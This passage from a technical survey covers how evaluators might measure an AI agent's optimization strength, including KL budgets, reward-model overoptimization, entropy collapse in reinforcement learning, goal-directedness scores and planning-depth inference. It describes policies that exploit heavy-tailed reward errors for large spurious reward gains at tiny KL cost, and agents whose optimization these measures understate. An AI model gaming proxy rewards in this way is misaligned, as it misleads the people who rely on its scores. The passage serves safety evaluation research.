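The bound is nearly exact when every answer is so rare under the reference that $n$ draws almost never repeat one. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. The bound is loose when the reference already gives the best answer often. In Beirami and colleagues' example, the reference gives heads or tails with equal probability, and heads earns the higher reward. As $n$ grows, the bound keeps increasing, but the KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

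In the supplier example, the best of four random suppliers saves 5.86 units on average, and the true departure from random choice is 0.90 bits, close to the bound of 0.92. The best of a thousand draws is almost certainly the supplier that saves 7, which is a departure of 3 bits, while the bound is 8.5. Because the bound overstates the departure, an evaluator who uses it to check a limit errs on the safe side, but using it to compare best-of-$n$ with another method could make the comparison badly wrong.

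### What the budget buys

In the 2022 experiments on proxy reward models, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold model's score against the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

$$R(d)=d\,(A-B\ln d),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants that vary with the size of the proxy model. A little calculus shows what this implies. The score peaks at $d=e^{A/B-1}$ and is back where it started when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times the one at the peak. Past that point, the optimized model is worse than the model before optimization.

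The same curve appears in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length during training didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

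KL divergence does not measure optimization strength by itself, because the same number of nats can have different effects under different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning had a higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ at the same stage of improvement or decline, although the relation between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for the two methods. The likely reason is that some of the departure in reinforcement learning has nothing to do with the reward, like the gap in the supplier table. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

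How far it pays to go also depends on the data behind the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained small proxy models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on feedback from a gold model with 70 billion. Performance grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL budget. The fit was excellent, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%, and held for both best-of-$n$ and softmax-style reweighting. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, spending more brings no gain, and doubling the data moves that point only slightly. So no single number of nats can serve as a safe limit for every system. An evaluator would need to know how much evidence supports the reward before deciding how much pressure it can bear.

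### Entropy collapse

Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In these runs entropy often falls quickly toward zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied it in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$ with

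$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and its training data but hardly at all on the choice of algorithm. Performance reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches 0. In one family of models, a curve fitted to only the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

This looks like the frontier in the supplier example, where more savings leave less room for randomness. But Cui and colleagues don't claim that the law is universal, and they point out that groups working with other models or other training data saw different patterns. Falling entropy therefore may not reliably measure rising optimization.

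The clearest evidence against that conclusion comes from clipping. The usual algorithms have a model write several answers to a problem, then raise the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lower it in the worse ones. Clipping stops moving a token's probability further from its old value once it has changed by a set fraction, typically 20% of that value. A token that starts at 50% can gain ten percentage points before it reaches the upper limit, while a token that starts at 1% can gain only a fifth of a point. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops rare tokens from becoming even rarer.

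Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested clipping with a reward decided by a coin flip, so the model's answers did not affect the reward and there was nothing to optimize. Entropy still fell steadily with clipping. Without clipping, entropy rose, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test often improved at the same time.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated the two limits and confirmed that the lower one raises entropy and the upper one reduces it. With the standard settings the upper limit has the larger effect, so coin-flip rewards lowered entropy in all three families of models tested. The effect depends on language models being confident before this training starts. One small model initially gave a single token at least a 90% chance at 78% of positions. A network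 with random initial weights, whose choices are close to uniform, did not show the same fall in entropy.

Real rewards lower entropy too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, ran a version of training that makes only one update per batch of answers, so clipping never applies. Entropy still dropped sharply within 50 steps and ended near zero. An entropy curve therefore reflects both the reward and the clipping rule, and nobody can separate the two effects from the curve alone. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, showed that rounding probabilities to a common 16-bit format lowers entropy further, because it makes tokens hit the upper clipping limit more often and the lower one less often.

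Developers can also deliberately keep entropy high. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable bonus to keep entropy near its starting value, and the model became more accurate on a mathematics contest than the one whose entropy had collapsed. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied across tests, from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered entropy on a schedule by changing the clipping limits during training.

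*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that performance fell both when entropy collapsed and when it exploded. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that maintained its entropy while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. For an evaluator, the main risk is that a model becomes much better at reaching a goal while its entropy looks the same as before training.

Entropy seems to track variety. Park and colleagues trained one model under 15 combinations of clipping limits and found that entropy was strongly associated with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but had no clear relation to the attempts' average accuracy.

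### Varied wording, identical outcomes

Nearly all of these experiments report the average entropy per token, which can differ greatly from the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose the random agent and the maximizer are both language models that write a 200-token order to a supplier. The random agent picks a supplier uniformly and then fills in a fixed form. The choice has 3 bits of entropy and the form adds none, so the average is 0.015 bits per token. The maximizer always orders from the best supplier but varies its wording, with 1 bit of entropy per token. Measured by token entropy, the maximizer looks more than sixty times as random as the random agent.

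KL divergence is safer here because, when measured on texts, it may overstate the change in outcomes but doesn't understate it. Different texts can lead to the same outcome, and grouping them by outcome can't increase the divergence. So if both policies face the same environment, the divergence between their texts is at least as large as the divergence between their outcomes. Keeping the divergence of a model's whole output within a budget therefore keeps the divergence of its outcomes within that budget too. The overstatement can be large, because a change in writing style also adds to the divergence.

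The budget has to cover the whole output, however, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which by the best-of-$n$ bound is enough to pick the best of about 60,000 answers.

### Small budgets and extreme outcomes

Some theorists treat optimization strength as an input to a model of the agent. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a target, a starting distribution over states of the world and a number $k$, called optimizing power. At $k=0$ the distribution is unchanged. Raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of the target, and as $k$ grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where the target is close to its maximum. The paper's main example is the softmax weighted by the starting distribution, with $k$ in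 place of $\beta$.

They illustrate the danger with an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains crash. The agent's values are the same except that it values the crash at 1. The softmax starts from a uniform distribution, so at $k=0$ the chance of a crash is 25% and the average human value is 0.5. At $k=1$ the chance is 31%, and at $k=10$ it is 70%, with an average human value of 0.26. That last distribution is only 0.95 bits from uniform, so with this few options, a budget of 1 bit is enough to allow a 70% chance of a crash.

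Cross and colleagues prove that this fragility is general. If people rate no state as perfect, a training process that can leave even one state's value wrong may produce a target that, if pursued without limit, drives human value to its minimum. They take this as a reason to limit optimization and not rely on training alone. But the theorem concerns the limit of infinite power, so it doesn't identify a safe value of $k$. Evaluators also can't measure $k$ in general. The paper's definition allows an optimizer that jumps straight to the best state at any $k$ above zero, so optimizers with the same $k$ can behave very differently.

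A low KL divergence can permit extreme outcomes even when there are a great many options. KL divergence is an average over what the policy does, so a policy can make a very rare outcome thousands of times more likely while increasing the divergence only slightly, as long as the outcome stays fairly rare. Kwa and colleagues (2024) found that this can lead to catastrophe in training on human feedback when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are far more common than under a bell curve.

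Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward of at least $x$ is $1/x^2$, for $x$ of 1 or more, and that the very high rewards are errors. The average reward is 2. Now let a policy behave like the reference 99% of the time and choose among outcomes with rewards above 1,000 in the remaining 1%. The reference reaches such outcomes once in a million tries. If $\varepsilon$ is their probability under the new policy and $p$ their probability under the reference, the KL divergence is

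$$\varepsilon\log_2\frac{\varepsilon}{p}+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p},$$

which comes to 0.12 bits. The average reward rises from 2 to about 22, and none of that gain is real. Using rewards above 100,000, and only 0.01% of the time, gives the same increase for 0.002 bits. There is no lower limit to this cost, because the reward grows much faster than the logarithm of its rarity. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would cost at least 289 bits.

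KL divergence is therefore an unreliable safety limit when tails are heavy, and a tighter budget doesn't fix this. The evaluator also needs to know the largest ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, which is 10,000 in the first case even though the divergence is only 0.12 bits. A quantilizer caps this ratio. A cap of 10 would rule out this policy, and an outcome that the reference reaches once in a million tries could come up at most ten times in a million.

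## Estimating from choices how closely an agent pursues a known goal

Entropy and KL divergence don't depend on the goal. An evaluator who has a particular goal in mind can estimate from the agent's choices how closely it pursues that goal. The usual method is inverse planning, which infers from the agent's actions the goal and the planner (the procedure that turns a goal into actions) that most likely produced them. Here the goal is given, so the evaluator only has to infer the planner.

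### Fitting β to a record of choices

The simplest planner is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$. Suppose an evaluator watches an agent make $n$ purchases, $a_1,\dots,a_n$. The logarithm of the probability that a softmax agent would make exactly these purchases is

$$\ell(\beta)=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(a_i)-n\ln\sum_a e^{\beta u(a)}.$$

Maximum likelihood picks the $\beta$ that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

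$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[u],$$

so the best $\beta$ is the one at which the model saves as much on average as the agent did. That is 0 for the random agent, 1.10 for the top-two agent and about −0.1 for the habit agent. The maximizer has no finite estimate, because a larger $\beta$ always fits it better.

With few observed choices, the estimate of $\beta$ can overstate how hard an agent optimizes. An agent that takes the best supplier 90% of the time has a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row, and after such a run the estimate is infinite.

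More seriously, $\beta$ has no fixed scale. It appears in the model only multiplied by utility, so doubling all the utility numbers halves the estimate of $\beta$. If the company counts its savings in half-units, the top-two agent's $\beta$ drops from 1.10 to 0.55, though its purchases are the same. An evaluator can still use $\beta$ to compare two agents on one task, but a rule such as "$\beta$ must stay below 1" has no consistent meaning across tasks.

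### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. They propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much attributing the goal improves our predictions.

To compute it, consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, take the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single decision these are the softmax policies, with $\beta$ running from minus infinity to infinity. Then find the policy in this set that best predicts the agent's actions, and subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess:

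$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_u}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{D}\Bigl(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\Pi_u$ is the set of most-random policies, $D$ runs over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has at $D$.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The softmax policy that matches the mouse satisfies

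$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=0.8,$$

which gives $e^{2\beta}=4$ and $\beta=\ln 2$. The average log-probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. A uniform guess gets $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that any mouse can score on one two-way choice.

For the top-two agent, the best-fitting softmax policy assigns the agent's choices an average log-probability of −1.38 bits, compared with −3 bits for a uniform guess, so MEG is 1.62 bits. MEG is 0 bits for the random agent, 3 bits for the maximizer and about 0.03 bits for the habit agent.

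The habit agent's score is positive even though it saves less than the random agent, because knowing a goal that an agent works against also helps predict its behavior. An agent that always chose the worst supplier would score 3 bits, the same as the maximizer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version of the score, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random. An evaluator setting a limit on the pursuit of money would want the signed version.

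MEG solves the problem of scale because its score stays the same when the utilities are multiplied by a nonzero number and a constant is added. Rescaling this way changes the values of expected utility, but not which policies share a value or which of those policies is the most random. The set $\Pi_u$ therefore stays the same, and a change in $\beta$ cancels the rescaling. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the log-probability of a perfect mouse's move from −0.13 to −0.018 nats, even though the mouse's behavior hadn't changed.

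MEG can't fall below zero, because the uniform policy is always in the set. It is at most the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions, since no prediction can assign an action a probability above 1. An agent reaches this upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If two suppliers tied for best, always buying from one of them would score just 2 bits, because the goal can't be used to predict which of the two the agent will choose. MEG is zero for any goal whose achievement the agent's decisions can't affect.

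### The same number as the least disturbance

These scores match Garrabrant's measure for every agent in the example except the habit agent, and the reason is easy to see. At the best-fitting $\beta$, the softmax policy and the agent have the same expected savings. The logarithm of the softmax probability is $\beta u(a)$ plus a constant, so it too has the same average under both policies. Under the softmax policy that average is minus the entropy, which gives

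$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\log_2 8-H(\pi_\beta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,b).$$

Garrabrant's measure uses the policy closest to the baseline among those that save at least as much as the agent. With a uniform baseline, this is the policy with the highest entropy, which is again $\pi_\beta$ if the agent saves at least as much as the baseline. So for one decision with a uniform baseline, predicting an agent from its goal and measuring its least disturbance are the same calculation. This holds only when the arguments of the KL divergence are in the order used here, not in the order mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel originally used.

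Like Garrabrant's measure, MEG therefore understates how hard an agent optimizes when the agent mixes extreme choices with random ones. An agent that picks the best supplier 90% of the time and otherwise chooses among all eight at random has a MEG of 1.89 bits, compared with 3 bits for the maximizer.

### Computing MEG over many steps

Most agents make a series of decisions, each of which changes the next situation. The most random policy for a given expected utility is then a softmax over long-run values, which MacDermott and colleagues compute by soft value iteration. At the last step $n$, the value of an action is just its expected utility. Earlier values follow by working backward:

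$$Q_t(d\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[U_t+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{d'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d'\mid s')}\Bigr].$$

The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the value of the best next action.

The algorithm starts from some $\beta$, computes these values and forms the policy $\pi_\beta\propto e^{\beta Q}$. It then compares the agent's expected utility with that of the model, because the slope of the predictive accuracy is

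$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U].$$

$\beta$ goes up if the agent did better than the model and down if it did worse. The accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$, so these steps lead to the global maximum. For a perfect agent, $\beta$ grows without bound, but the score still approaches its finite value.

The slope depends on the agent only through its expected utility. Since the accuracy is always zero at $\beta=0$, the same is true of known-utility MEG on a given task. This measure usefully converts expected utility to a scale with a natural zero and a ceiling, but it can't distinguish two agents that achieve the same expected utility in very different ways.

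MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows it an extra square upward 30% of the time. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The policies made a random move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and the best move otherwise.

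| Share of random moves | MEG for the task's reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.04 |

From 70% on, the score was below 0.01. The score should fall as moves become more random, but the size of the drop is worrying. In the paper's other experiment, the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, so making one move in ten at random seems to have removed most of the score, probably because random moves next to a cliff are so damaging. An evaluator who saw only the 2.4 could easily mistake a near-perfect optimizer for a weak one.

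The evaluator can replace the policy with a record of what the agent did. The resulting estimate, which the paper calls unbiased, is unbiased only if $\beta$ is fixed in advance. Choosing $\beta$ to fit the record raises the score a little. The random agent's true score is 0, but after ten purchases its estimated score averages about 0.07 bits per purchase, which is higher than the habit agent's true score.

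### Inferring how much an agent searches

A softmax model treats every error as noise, and makes an error less likely only if it loses the agent more reward. Real agents also make errors because the right answer is hard to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route takes more search to find. The best route is equally good in both cases, so a softmax model makes the same prediction for both.

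Limited search also leads to sequences of errors that noise rarely produces. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), an agent uses up a key to get closer to a gem and then can't reach the gem, because it didn't look far enough ahead to see that it needed two other keys. The paper models such an agent as a planner that explores a limited number of states, acts on the partial plan and then plans again. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models both noise and limited search, with one parameter for how closely actions follow the agent's estimates and another for how many search steps go into those estimates.

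Jacob and colleagues make the search budget the thing to be inferred. They choose a search procedure that can stop at any point and still return an answer, and ask how likely each budget $m$ makes the observed actions. The probability of an action is

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,m),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $p(m)$ is the distribution of budgets for one agent or group of agents. Fitting the model means finding the $p(m)$ that makes the record most likely. This is affordable because a search of 20 steps passes through the answers for steps 1 to 19 on the way.

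The first test used simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A softmax model predicted 20%, and its fitted $\beta$ hardly differed between agents that looked 1 step ahead and those that looked 20. The test was easy, though, because the simulated agents used the same search procedure as the method's model.

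The evidence from people is more mixed. Jacob and colleagues studied 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colors to a listener. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player would understand. The fitted budgets looked sensible, with the weakest pairs using words literally and stronger pairs sometimes reasoning a step further. But when the researchers grouped the games by difficulty, their method picked the right color slightly less often than softmax did, 82.7% against 83.5%.

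In chess, the budget was the number of positions in a search tree. The researchers trained networks on about 6 million human moves, then fitted budgets to 75,000 moves by players of known rating. Budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for imitation without search. Because this difference is so small, the budgets are more convincing as a ranking than as counts of the positions players considered.

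### Planning depth in a board game

The most careful work of this kind is about people. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the most promising one. It drops low-scoring continuations, adds noise to its scores and sometimes omits a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best continuation in the tree.

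The model predicted 40.8% of 40 people's moves in games not used to fit it. Although it was fitted only to their moves, it also predicted, less closely, how long they thought and where they looked. That is good evidence that it captures something about the search itself.

Thirty other people then played five sessions. Their fitted depth increased by about one move, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. According to the model, 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer oversights. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth increased by nearly one move over their first hundred games.

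Another experiment limited each move to 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Depth increased with the time allowed, as it should if it measures computation. But people didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more when they had more time. An evaluator who looked only at results would have missed the extra search.

The absolute depths are harder to trust than the increase with practice, which appeared under every stopping threshold the researchers tried. The fitted depths of 4 to 6 moves are higher than people report. In the model, search stops at random and often continues after the choice is settled. A more sensible stopping rule gives lower depths, but researchers can't tell from the moves alone which rule is right. A later study, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on a very large set of games to estimate how well people's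 moves can be predicted at best. Researchers can compare the planning model with that estimate to judge how much it misses.

Inferred depth also depends on what the task demands. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required a minimum planning depth ranging from 1 to 8. A planner with exactly the depth each puzzle required best explained their moves. If an AI system behaves the same way, a shallow inferred depth on easy tests is weak evidence of how far ahead it would plan on a hard one.

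### Chess ratings from the moves alone

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measure skill without modeling the player's search at all. They had the chess program Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position, searching to a depth of 13. If a move is worse than the best one by $\delta$, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is already ahead, the player's attraction to it is

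$$y=e^{-(\delta/s)^c}.$$

The sensitivity $s$ measures how small a difference the player notices, with lower values for better players. The consistency $c$ measures how reliably the player avoids moves that look inferior. If $c$ were 1 and the attractions were rescaled to add up to 1, the player's choices would follow a softmax with $\beta=1/s$. Regan and Haworth found that a different conversion from attractions to probabilities worked better.

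They fitted the model to tournament games between players of nearly equal rating, with at least 5,000 positions for each rating level. These are the results for 2006 to 2009:

| Elo rating | Sensitivity $s$ | Consistency $c$ | Agreement with the program's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% |

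The relation is smooth, apart from a small reversal between ratings of 1900 and 1800, and the values hardly changed over thirty years. For players rated 2500, $s$ was 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s.

Regan and Haworth had to fit their model to the frequencies of the choices directly, because maximum likelihood, the obvious method, gave predictions that were badly wrong about how often players chose the best move and how large their errors were. A one-parameter softmax fitted by maximum likelihood matches the average utility of the observed choices exactly, but Regan and Haworth's model has no such guarantee.

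The method also needs a judge that is stronger than the player. By the paper's estimate, Rybka 3 at this depth played at a level of 2650 to 2700, about as well as the strongest group it was judging. When an agent is stronger than its judge, some of its best moves count as errors, and its measured strength stops rising in the range where a safety evaluator most needs the measurement.

### Language models in games

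Researchers have applied these ideas to language models by having them play simple games for numerical payoffs. They usually measure the depth of the models' strategic reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined this with softmax choice. In their model, a level-$k$ player has a rationality parameter of $\gamma k$, where $\gamma$ is a game-specific scale, and the levels follow a distribution with mean $\tau$. They had 22 language models play 13 games, 30 times each, and fitted $\tau$ and $\gamma$ separately for each game by maximum likelihood.

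The scores varied widely with the game and the prompt. In the basic competitive game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, GPT-o1 had a $\tau$ of 4.74 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.08. In the basic mixed-motive game, where each player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation, GPT-o1 had 0.14 and DeepSeek-R1 had 2.72. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its $\tau$ from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game.

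Differences in depth of reasoning alone probably don't explain this much variation. The fit assumes that each model pursues only its own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting the other player always gives a higher payoff, a model that cooperates out of concern for the other player would get the same low score as one that can't work out its best move. Either could explain GPT-o1's score of 0.14.

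The game also limits what choices can reveal about an agent's depth of reasoning. If one action is best whatever the opponent does, every player from level 1 up prefers it, so choosing it reveals almost nothing about depth. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes that many existing games can't reveal reasoning beyond a certain depth. The model fitted to the choices can also limit the estimate. *CHBench* (2025) fits only levels 0 to 3, so it can't detect deeper reasoning in a language model.

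### The goal, the environment and the planner

All these methods assume that the evaluator has correctly identified the agent's goal. That is a safe assumption for tournament chess players, who want to win, but a trained agent's goal may be uncertain. The habit agent's score of 0.03 bits shows that a score for one goal is little evidence of how closely an agent pursues another.

These methods also need access to the environment, or at least a good model of it. MEG requires running other policies in the agent's environment and recording the results, and the computation may become intractable in large environments. The chess and board-game methods need the exact rules and a value for every move the player could have made, but the possible actions of an agent that answers email and negotiates contracts can't be listed this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness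 in Language Model Agents* adds that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, such as full observability and perfect generalization to new environments.

The assumption about the planner is the easiest to overlook, because a wrong planner can still fit well. Suppose an agent accepts any supplier that saves at least 4 units, choosing at random among the four that do. It saves 5.5 units on average, and the best softmax fit has a $\beta$ of 0.46. A true softmax agent with that $\beta$ also saves 5.5 on average, so the two get the same MEG. If a ninth supplier then offers savings of 70, the softmax agent picks it virtually every time, while the other agent picks it one time in five. If the 70 comes from a fraudulent invoice, the two agents pose very different risks, and the evaluator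 could not have distinguished them by their average savings on the original eight suppliers.

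## Measuring an agent whose goal is unknown

An evaluator who doesn't know an agent's goal could try many candidate goals and keep the one that best predicts the agent's choices, but this search always finds a goal that fits. For example, the habit agent scores about −0.03 bits on the signed version of MEG when the candidate goal is to save money, but the full 3 bits when the goal is to buy from the supplier it already uses.

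*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports that a policy, however complex, is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, one such combination has an environment where a single departure from the policy makes the goal permanently unreachable. If a policy that randomizes is optimal, so is each of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can't be the only optimal one.

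McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for anyone hoping to recognize agents by their behavior. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. But they also suspect that such a made-up goal would rarely, if ever, help explain a real agent. A useful measure must therefore exclude goals that merely restate what the agent did.

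### Scoring a class of goals

MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG from one utility function to a class $\mathcal U$ by taking the highest score that any member achieves:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi).$$

The evaluator can specify the class of utility functions directly or name some target variables. If the evaluator names variables, the class contains every utility function of those variables. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score, so a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't has effectively only three possible goals. It can want the cheese, want to avoid it or not care.

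The choice of class makes a large difference. The table gives signed scores in bits for the four agents under three classes.

| Agent | Only "save as much as possible" | Any goal for which saving more is never worse | Any goal at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-two | 1.62 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximizer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Habit | −0.03 | 0.68 | 3 |

If every goal is allowed, a softmax policy can match the agent as closely as we like, because we can set each supplier's utility to the logarithm of the agent's probability of choosing it. The score is then 3 bits minus the policy entropy, so it carries no more information than the entropy. In the middle column, the goal that best fits the habit agent is "save at least 3 units". Five suppliers satisfy that goal equally well, so it predicts the agent's choice with probability 1/5, compared with 1/8 for a random guess.

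The same problem affects language models. A deterministic policy always gets the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise scoring a language model on variables in the world that its text affects, rather than on the text itself. But if the agent's goal depends on a variable the evaluator left out, its score may be misleadingly low.

One theorem makes it easier to choose variables. Suppose purchases affect next month's budget only through tonight's bank balance. Then the agent's score for the class of all goals about next month's budget can't exceed its score for the class of all goals about tonight's balance. This holds because any goal about the budget has an equivalent goal about the balance, which assigns each balance the average utility of the budgets it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both goals, so the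 most random policies are also the same. MacDermott and colleagues call tonight's balance a pseudo-terminal goal, because an agent that pursues it only as a means looks like one that pursues it as an end. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to measure distant outcomes, provided that the chosen variables cover every route by which the agent can affect them, including any second bank account.

To search a class of goals, MacDermott and colleagues use a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state. They repeatedly adjust the network and the rationality parameter $\beta$ to make the predictions more accurate. This search can get stuck at a goal that is better than similar goals but not the best in the class, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A high score shows that the agent strongly pursues something, but a low score can't confirm that the agent is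 below a limit, because the search may have failed.

The search was tested in CliffWorld, a grid with a cliff along its top row, by enlarging the goal from one square to four. Each policy was optimal for its own version of the task.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the task's reward | MEG found by searching for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
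| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of optimization, and the score for the task's reward falls by about half. The searched score hardly changes, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the reward it was optimal for. In the one-square case, the search found a score of 34.3, while the task's own reward scores 37.8, so the lower bound from the search can be loose.

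The search also corrects a misleading result from the tests with a known goal. A policy with 10% random moves scored only 2.4 in those tests, but it scores 26.1 for a goal that the search found. With half the moves random, the score was 0.20 for the known goal and 2.9 for the goal found by the search. With 70% or more random moves, neither score was above about 0.1, so searching a wider class of goals didn't make random behavior look purposeful.

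### Goals against mechanical rules

Another way to exclude contrived goals is to make them compete with explanations that involve no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system: as an agent, which pursues a goal, and as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. If $x$ is what the system observed and $y$ is what it did, the probability that it is an agent is

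$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all agents considered, and $M_d$ is the same average over devices. The formula assumes the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand.

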